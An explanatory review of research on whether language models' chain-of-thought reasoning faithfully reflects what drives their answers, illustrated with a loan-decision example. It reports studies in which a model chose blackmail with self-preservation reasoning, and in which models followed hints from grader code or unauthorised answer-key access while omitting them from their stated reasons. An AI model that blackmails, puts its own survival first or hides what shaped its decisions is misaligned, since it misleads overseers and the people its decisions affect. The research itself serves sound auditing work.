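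These experiments are a good argument against trusting a loan officer's stated reason, but they don't make a model's more reliable. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents. Training can teach a model to conceal what it is doing, and people don't normally receive such training. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, while law and morality limit the inspection of a person's thoughts.

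The point about training is doubtful, since a loan officer also soon learns which reasons the compliance department accepts. The point about inspection is stronger. A lender can run a counterfactual test on its model without understanding the activations, and the model will have no memory of the first application. Nobody can test a loan officer this way, so it seems reasonable to expect more evidence for a model's reasons.

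### Whether models can report their own states

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also suggests a way to test models. If a model has some access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. To test this in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own replies to imaginary prompts, such as what the second character of a reply would be. They then trained other models on the same facts about those replies. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted the Llama model's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The researchers could not get this result on more complex tasks. Predicting a reply is also easier than explaining it, because a model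 might work out what it would say without identifying what caused it.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no evidence that models have special access to their own knowledge of language. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

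In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested models' self-reports by altering their internal activations. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not identify it by reading. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The model therefore had some access to its internal state, but its reports were unreliable even at the best setting.

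In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The result resembles choice blindness, except that the model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations. This is a form of self-knowledge, but changing those activations was enough to mislead the model.

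In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) repeated the injection test on a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. The model also named the concept about 20% of the time, but its performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by offering a list of concepts to choose from. It was better at judging how strong an injection was, answering correctly up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

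*Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), describes the experiment closest to the lender's problem. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as loans or apartments, using randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only the choices, but the models could later report the weights with some accuracy. Further training on correct reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for decisions that this training had not covered. This suggests that developers could train models to explain more faithfully how they weigh facts. But the researchers could grade the reports only because they had chosen the weights themselves, which the lender has not done.

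## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

A lender that doesn't know which facts drove its model's decision can still alter the chain of thought and see whether the decision changes. This tests the first two of Barez and colleagues' four conditions, causal relevance and causal dependence. The lender needs to be able to read and edit the full chain of thought, which rules out services that return only a summary.

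### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways. The table applies these alterations to the invented chain of thought from the loan example: "Two missed payments. Only eight months at the address, and the policy warns about short stays. Decline."

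| Test | Altered text | Result that would count against the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "Two missed payments." | The decision stays the same, so the later sentences made no difference |
| Insert a mistake | "No missed payments", after which the model carries on in its own words | The model still declines, so it was not relying on that sentence |
| Replace it with filler | "… … … …" | The model does as well as with the real text, so it needed the extra tokens but not the words |
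| Paraphrase it | "The applicant has missed two payments", after which the model carries on | The decisions get worse, so the original wording carried information that a reader would not notice |

The researchers used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. Most chains were three to six sentences long. Five of the sets show how widely the results varied. The first two columns of figures are averages over every point where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

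| Questions | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
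| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Its answer depended on the written steps here, but on the easy science questions it nearly always gave the same answer however the researchers changed them.

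A model can depend on its written reasoning without benefiting from it. On the logic questions, the reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet altering it changed the answers more often than on any other question set except algebra. On HellaSwag, the reasoning lowered accuracy.

The other two tests found nothing suspicious at the time. The model was no more accurate with rows of dots than when it answered immediately, and paraphrasing made little difference.

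Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, whose difficulty the researchers could control, answers depended less on the written steps as models grew and as the sums got easier. This is probably because a capable model can often find the answer without writing anything. The researchers suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, which is a problem for a lender if that model also makes worse decisions.

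### Models that can use filler

The filler result does not hold for newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had models answer 907 mostly easy competition math problems immediately, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. When the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, it got 51%, and dots or 300 words of dummy Latin text worked about as well. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model to show a measurable benefit from filler or from repeating the problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger effect on questions that require chaining three facts, where counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

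If filler gives these models room to compute, a sensible-looking sentence about missed payments might do the same. But filler had a small effect compared with real reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same competition problems when it could write out its working.

Filler also complicates the test, because a model that gives the same answer after a long row of dots may have used the dots to redo the work. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "...", following earlier work that found repeated filler makes measurements less reliable.

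### Edits the model would not write

If a tester inserts "No missed payments" into a model's reasoning, but the application lists two, the model may ignore the inserted sentence as an error, even if it would have relied on a sentence it had written itself. An unchanged decision is then weak evidence that the model's decisions don't depend on its written reasoning.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of editing a model's reasoning. In one test scenario, a model could blackmail someone over an affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning. Sentences they had written themselves, or copied from other chains of thought, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. They then had the model write many possible next sentences from the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning. These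 had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether. Tests that use handwritten edits can therefore make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore reran the model until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text, then measured the effect. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and the model's choices hardly changed without them. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. This result suggests that self-preservation was closer to a justification than a motive, although a reader of the original text would have taken it for the motive.

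### Removing a step from the weights

A model may still know that short stays at an address predict default, and use that knowledge, even if the sentence saying so is removed and never comes back. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the model's weights.

1. The model answers a question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
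2. They split the chain of thought into sentences and choose one.
3. They adjust the weights, in layers thought to store facts, so that the model becomes less likely to produce that sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. A penalty discourages changes to how it handles four unrelated sentences.
4. They check that the sentence has become less likely, that the model still gives the same answers to 20 other questions, and that its general knowledge has survived.
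5. They ask the altered model the original question again, without letting it reason in writing. A different answer suggests that the model was using what the sentence said.
6. They go back to the original weights and repeat the procedure with the next sentence.

They tested four small models on four sets of questions. Making a model unlearn at least one step changed its answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. With one Llama model on harder school science questions, unlearning changed 40% of the answers and inserting mistakes changed 16%. When the altered models wrote out their reasoning again, it usually supported the new answer.

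If the answer doesn't change, the edit may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another route to the same answer, or the sentence may never have affected the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower limit on how much of the reasoning is faithful. They also found that stronger edits changed more answers and took this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. General damage to the model could produce the same pattern, although the checks in step 4 make that less likely.

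The researchers also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. This is direct evidence that a step can seem plausible to people without being faithful.

For a loan decision, unlearning could test whether the model relies on a general belief about short stays. It is less suited to testing whether the model relies on the applicant's two missed payments, because that information comes from the application rather than the model's weights. Changing the application is the simpler way to test that.

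Because there are many tests, a company could report whichever one its model passes. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one test at a time, then gave them the others. Training on one text-altering test improved the result on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the unlearning test improved results on other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests evidently measure different things, so a good result on one can't replace the others.

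### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Cutting the text short shows what a model would answer at that point. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: using a probe, stopping the model and making it answer, and showing the text so far to another language model, which could say that it was too early to tell.

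The experiments used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the model reading the text could not identify the answer until later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the question ended, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

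In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. The researchers call this reasoning performative because the text reads as deliberation after the model has apparently settled on its answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy.

On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods began near chance and improved together, so the answer was appearing in the text at about the rate the model was finding it. The researchers measured this as the gap between the rates at which the text-reading model and the probe gained accuracy during the reasoning, with zero meaning equal rates.

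| Model | Gap on MMLU | Gap on graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A model may still change its answer after a probe can read one from its activations. In another example, about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one answer before DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a difference between two versions of the language and changed its answer. The change appeared in both the text and the probe's predictions. Remarks in which a model reconsiders or backtracks were about half as common per step in the confident responses, so most of them probably reflect real uncertainty.

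An early decision doesn't make the text false either. A model could decide at once to refuse because of the missed payments, then accurately write that they were the reason. But altering the text can't confirm this, because the decision no longer depends on the text. The problem may arise often, because many questions don't require written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. It made much less difference elsewhere and sometimes reduced accuracy.

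A lender can measure how much a chain of thought changes its model's decisions by having the model decide a few hundred applications with and without one. If the decisions hardly differ, the lender will learn little about why the model made them from tests that alter the written steps.

### How much each step matters

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a single step without writing any artificial text. They borrow the idea of advantage from reinforcement learning:

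$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the question together with everything the model has written so far, and *a* is the next step. *V(s)* is the chance that the model, continuing from *s*, will reach its original final answer. *Q(s,a)* is the same chance after *a* is added. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue from each point 50 times.

Suppose that 30 of 50 continuations end in refusal when the model has written only "Two missed payments". After it adds the sentence about the eight months and the lending policy, 47 of 50 do. The advantage of that sentence is 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34, so it made refusal much more likely. Advantage can also measure progress towards the correct answer, but a lender doesn't know the correct answer when it makes the decision.

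Two steps can look alike but have very different effects. While solving a competition geometry problem, one model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and decided to check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Much later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." That check uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

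Fifty continuations are too few to detect small differences between neighbouring steps, so Du and colleagues looked for places where the chance moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In simulations where the chance rose steadily over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. The researchers estimate that such gradual rises occur in at most 13% of real responses.

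Most of the experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps the smallest model wrote. Responses to hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one, while those to easier problems often had none. This pattern fits the results from cutting the text and from probes.

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could find these steps by giving language models the full text and asking them to rate every step's importance. They scored the ratings on a standard measure of how well a ranking puts the right items first. Because the measured advantages are estimates, even a perfect judge would fall short of a perfect score, so the researchers calculated the best score anyone could expect. The best judge achieved about a ninth of that score on one set of problems and a sixth on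 another.

Training helped mainly with wrong answers. The researchers trained models on examples in which they had already measured each step's effect, and had the models pick out the 0.5% of steps they rated most important. The results below are for problems similar to those in training.

| Final answer | Picked steps that were consequential | Best that could be expected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 55–60% | about 61% |
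| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

Responses with wrong answers may be easier because the step that mattered is often the one that states the answer. The largest judge had only 32 billion parameters, and judges improved with size, so today's best models might do better. But the trained models gained little from being larger, which suggests that the text of a correct solution contains few clues to which steps mattered. A loan officer who reads the chain of thought and picks out the sentence that seems decisive is attempting the same task.

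Advantage doesn't measure whether a step was necessary. Du and colleagues mention a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its reasoning. Each calculation may be essential, but none has any advantage, because the model would have done it anyway. If every continuation mentions the missed payments and ends in refusal, the sentence about them scores zero even if the payments caused every refusal. To find out whether they did, the lender has to change the payment record in the application.

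The researchers seem to overlook this distinction in one of their conclusions. The share of responses that were likely to be correct throughout, from the first step to the last, rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its longer "thinking" mode. They take this to mean that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model still wrote out its reasoning in every continuation, so a high chance at the start shows only that the reasoning usually succeeds. Forced answers are better evidence of whether the model could have managed without it.

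### Text that depends on something unstated

Suppose the lender's model passes all these tests, so that changing its written reasons reliably changes its decisions. Something the text never mentions could still have determined which reasons the model wrote. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead it to emphasise the missed payments and omit a recent pay rise. The postcode would then affect the refusal through the written reasons.

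Macar and colleagues observed this by giving a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the suggested answer was wrong. They collected 40 chains of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. Then they removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of each chain of thought, and had it continue 100 times.

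The more of the old text the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer. Usually, the increase was gradual and no single sentence caused it. The hint had slightly affected many choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often signals reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. An auditor who tested only whether the answer depended on the text would have found that it did, but would have missed the influence of the professor's hint.

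## Testing whether stated reasons leave out what changed the answer

A tester who plants a hint like the professor's knows one thing that affected the model's answer, and can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Nobody knows such a thing about an ordinary loan decision. The hint test has five steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again in a new conversation, adding a cue that points to a different option.
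3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to that option.
4. Read the model's reasoning for each of these, or have another language model read it, and decide whether it credits the cue.
5. Divide the number that credit the cue by the number of switches.

Researchers usually call the result a faithfulness score. "Mention rate" is a more neutral name, because reasoning that leaves out the cue may still be accurate in everything it includes.

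A lender could add the note "Branch manager expects to decline" to a batch of applications and look for those that its model approves without the note and declines with it. If the model's reasoning for one of these declines cites only two missed payments, which were in the file both times, it leaves out the note that changed the decision.

### Correcting for chance

Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, so some switches to the hinted option are not caused by the hint. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint added, the model switches to the hinted option on 300 questions, switches to one of the other two options on 60, and keeps its answer on the rest. The model credits the hint in its reasoning in 108 of the 300 cases, a raw mention rate of 36%.

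The other 60 switches were to options the hint did not recommend, so the tester can treat them as chance. That is 30 for each of the two options. If chance switches are spread evenly, about 30 of the 300 switches to the hinted option were also due to chance. That leaves about 270 caused by the hint, and 108 out of 270 is 40%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used a correction of this kind in 2025. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give their score as

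$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{raw mention rate}}{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

where α adjusts for switches that happen by chance. In the example, α is 1 − 30/300 = 0.9, and 0.36 divided by 0.9 is 0.40.

Accidental switches are probably not spread evenly across the answer options, however. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 graduate-level science questions twice, with no hint either time. It got 52 wrong on the first attempt, and 16 of those right on the second. When a hint points to the correct answer, accidental switches therefore land on the hinted option more often than an even spread would predict, and the correction is too small. If 90 of the 300 switches in the example were accidental, the true mention rate would be 108 out of 210, or 51%. When the hint points to a wrong answer, many accidental switches go to the correct answer instead, and the correction may be too large.

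*CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, which make it less likely that a model gives the hinted answer by chance. All its hints point to wrong answers, and it uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. A lender would need another method, because a choice between approving and declining has no third option that could be used to estimate how often answers change by chance. It could run each original application several times to see how often the decision changes when the application stays the same.

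### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. They biased models towards particular answers, for example by giving them worked examples in which the answer was always in the same position. The models changed their answers but did not mention the pattern in their reasoning. Stereotypes also influenced their answers to questions about people from different social groups, without appearing in the reasoning.

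Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were only slightly better at mentioning hints that had changed their answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The rates were lower, at 20% and 29%, for hints that suggested misconduct, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. METR repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error.

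Claude's reasoning was also longer when it left out the hint, averaging 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 when it mentioned the hint. The Decoder takes this as a sign that models put considerable effort into misleading justifications. Another possible explanation is that harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and fewer mentions of the hint, and the mention rate did fall as questions got harder.

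*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints produced 10,276 switches that Young could score from the text. The overall mention rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal.

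| What the hint told the model | Switches | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

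Models were least likely to mention hints that relied on social pressure. The branch manager's note is most like the professor's opinion, so a lender shouldn't expect its model to mention the note reliably.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words associated with each hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who sees only the answer misses any mention of the hint that appears only in the reasoning.

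### Thirty models and the problem of the judge

A 2026 replication gave the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues to ten Claude models and twenty models from other developers. A largely automated research system ran the experiments. All thirty models followed wrong hints at least sometimes, though they followed correct ones more often.

All thirty models credited wrong hints in their reasoning more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes reached the correct answer without using the hint. The testers could only give a correct hint on a question the model had first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on another attempt. The testers therefore asked these questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model answered correctly at least once. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but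 every model still had a gap.

Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones, probably because only a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working and so needs to be addressed in it. If so, the branch manager's note would be hardest to detect in an application that already looked weak.

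Young's replication did not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than they had reported, and when it did follow them, it mentioned them 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in their study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention could all have contributed to the differences.

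The choice of judge could explain much of the difference in mention rates. When the testers in the replication used Claude 3 Opus, an older model, to read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the mention rate came close to the published one, but Claude Opus 4.8 found many more mentions in the same texts. The choice of judge can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 followed fewer hints, because the testers could see that from its answers alone. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 through two hosting companies, and the results agreed.

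One disputed case shows why judges disagree. The question was about an 87-year-old woman of sound mind who refuses insulin, and the hint was a planted piece of grading code that marked "seek a court order to appoint a legal guardian" as correct. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, but it also kept returning to the code while noting that it should not rely on it. It then chose the guardian and wrote a justification for the user that didn't mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning had credited the hint, because the model abandoned its own conclusion for the answer in the code, while Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not, because the model argued against using the code.

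Young's results also depended on the judge. The 69.7% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which counted a mention only if the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models, gave 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest mention rate of the twelve models under the second method, at 98.9%, but came seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. A company could therefore improve its model's score by changing only the judge.

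Anthropic has suggested that tests like these no longer work on its models because the models have largely stopped following the hints. Its 2025 report on the Claude 4 models stated that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, and "in some settings essentially not at all". A few months later, its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that the company had no viable tests of this kind. In the replication, however, newer Claude models still followed wrong hints often enough to measure, though less often than the older models Chen and colleagues had tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, followed 24% of the wrong hints that marked an answer with a black square.

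A more serious obstacle is that the judge in the replication could read only summaries of the reasoning for the newest Claude models and for all the GPT and Gemini models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints. An outsider can't tell whether the original reasoning also omitted the hints or only the summaries did.

### Ordering a model to disclose hints

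A model may leave out a simple hint because, unlike METR's harder clues, the hint can be used without writing out any reasoning. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that models often answer this kind of question in under 500 tokens, so they have little reason to repeat part of the prompt to keep track of it.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to report anything that might influence it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 11 models, using hints that were always wrong. Without added instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This rate isn't comparable with the mention rates above, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, but instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%.

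Models given this instruction also appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of a separate set of 220 trials that contained none. With the instruction, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and models followed wrong hints more often. Some of the false reports may come from the scoring, which looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and so might have counted a reply that began "I notice no hints". Even so, a lender that instructs its model to disclose every influence should test it on some applications with nothing to disclose and read what it writes about them.

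Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the replies were yes. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question suggested there was a hint, and the false reports show that models readily agree with such a suggestion.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to how researchers interpret these tests. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text can't list everything that affected the answer. They gave three small models hints, which were a professor's opinion, tags containing an answer, or black squares beside one option. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. Many of the same texts passed the filler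 or unlearning tests, including more than half for some models.

They then looked at what happens when a model gets more than one chance to mention the hint. If it omits the hint only for brevity, they argue, another sample of its reasoning should mention it. They generated 128 samples per question and calculated a measure called faithful@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint:

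$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*n* is the number of samples that switch to the hinted answer, and *c* is the number of those that mention the hint. The fraction is the chance that none of *k* drawn samples mentions the hint, and the researchers average the result over all questions.

Faithful@16 with the professor's opinion was close to 90% for a small Gemma model and below 50% for the other two small models. Extra samples made almost no difference to any of the three with the tags and the black squares. Among larger models, Qwen3-32B improved with all three kinds of hint, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters improved mainly with the professor's opinion. So by the researchers' own reasoning, brevity can't explain most of the small models' omissions for two of the three kinds of hint.

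The high figure for the professor is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 40 samples decline an application because of the branch manager's note, and 4 of them mention it. Faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%. The size of this rise depends heavily on the starting rate, and if no samples mentioned the note, the measure would stay at zero. This weakens the researchers' argument that if mentions were just luck, the measure would rise in a similar way for every kind of hint.

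The judge may have inflated the figures too. Zaman and Srivastava compared its decisions with their own and found that only 36% of the texts it had marked as mentioning the hint did so. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. Faithful@16 is more vulnerable to such errors because a single false mark among 16 samples counts as a success.

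The applicant receives only one letter, whatever caused the omission. If a manager's note changed the decision and the letter mentions only missed payments, it matters little to the applicant whether researchers call the letter unfaithful or incomplete. The criticism matters more to someone choosing between models, because it shows that a low mention rate does not prove that the written reasons had no effect.

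### Influence that passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how a hint can change an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Their method, causal mediation analysis, separates two routes by which the hint could work. The model might respond to the hint directly, whatever its reasoning says. Or the hint might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate them, the researchers combined questions and reasoning from different runs:

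$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here *x* is the original question, *x_h* is the question with the hint, *c* and *c_h* are the reasoning the model wrote for each, and *p* is the probability of the hinted answer. For the branch manager's note, the results might look like this.

| Application | Reasoning supplied to the model | Chance of refusal |
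|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 20% |
| With the note | Written without the note | 35% |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 45% |

The direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. The model is more likely to refuse after reading reasoning from the run with the note, even though the note is no longer in the file and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

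When the hint was the professor's opinion, the researchers found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. They conclude that reasoning which leaves out a hint isn't always made up after the decision. But as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with a professor's hint, the reasoning affects the answer, and a reader still can't learn from it what shaped that answer.

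### Tests without a planted hint

All of these tests use an influence that the tester invented. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One of their methods reverses a comparison. A tester asks, "Is applicant A a lower risk than applicant B?" and then, in a separate conversation, "Is applicant B a lower risk than applicant A?" If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. If it does so consistently, and supports each answer with a sensible argument about income and payment history, something other than those arguments is probably influencing it, perhaps a tendency to answer yes. The test doesn't identify the cause, and the tester has to repeat the questions to rule out chance.

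They also looked for silent corrections, as when a triangle's side changes from 16 to 13 without comment in an example from Barez and colleagues. A reader can find such corrections in a single text, without running the model again. These corrections show that some of the work happened outside the text, but they are easy to recognise only when a step is plainly right or wrong, as in arithmetic, and few steps in a loan decision are.

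Concept edits come closer to what a lender needs. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change one meaningful fact in a question at a time, then compare how much the change affects the answer with how often the model's explanations credit that fact. In one example from the study, described by Luo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man (candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (candidate B) for a nursing job. It chose A in 26% of its answers. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose A in 70%. The explanations often cited age and personal qualities, but none credited gender.

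A lender could do the same with the declined application, running each version 100 times. The figures here are invented.

| Change to the application | Refusals | Effect on refusals | Explanations that credit this fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | | |
| Clean payment record | 95 | 2 points | 95% |
| Longer stay at the address | 57 | 40 points | 5% |
| Higher income | 87 | 10 points | 30% |

Matton and colleagues summarise such results with the correlation between the last two columns. Here it is −0.84, so the explanations mostly credit the facts that mattered least. The correlation can be misleading because it doesn't measure how often the explanations mention any fact at all. If they credited the three facts 1%, 8% and 2% of the time, the correlation would be almost 1, although nearly every letter would leave out the address. A lender should therefore look at the whole table. It should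 also keep its edits realistic, since changing one fact can alter the meaning of others.

Luo and colleagues used this idea to make a model's decisions fit its explanations. A second language model lists the facts in the question, deletes those that the first explanation didn't cite as reasons, and asks the original model again in a new conversation. If the letter cites only missed payments, the model decides again without seeing the address. On questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The gains were smaller on questions about social stereotypes. One model's explanations cited different facts each time, so removing some unmentioned influences introduced others. The method also doesn't correct explanations that cite facts that had no effect, such as the missed payments in the table.

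### Predicting what the model will do next

A good explanation should also help people predict decisions they haven't seen. If a lender's model declined an applicant because of missed payments, someone who reads its reasoning should be able to predict that it would approve the same person with a clean record. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) measures this form of simulatability with a second language model as the reader.

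1. The reader sees a question, the first model's answer and its reasoning, and predicts its answer to a related question.
2. The reader makes the same prediction without seeing the reasoning.
3. The difference in accuracy shows how much the reasoning helped.

The comparison in the second step is necessary because many decisions are easy to predict. A reader might be right 80% of the time just by knowing what lenders usually do. To avoid this, Hase and Potts chose related questions on which the reader's own answer would differ from the model's.

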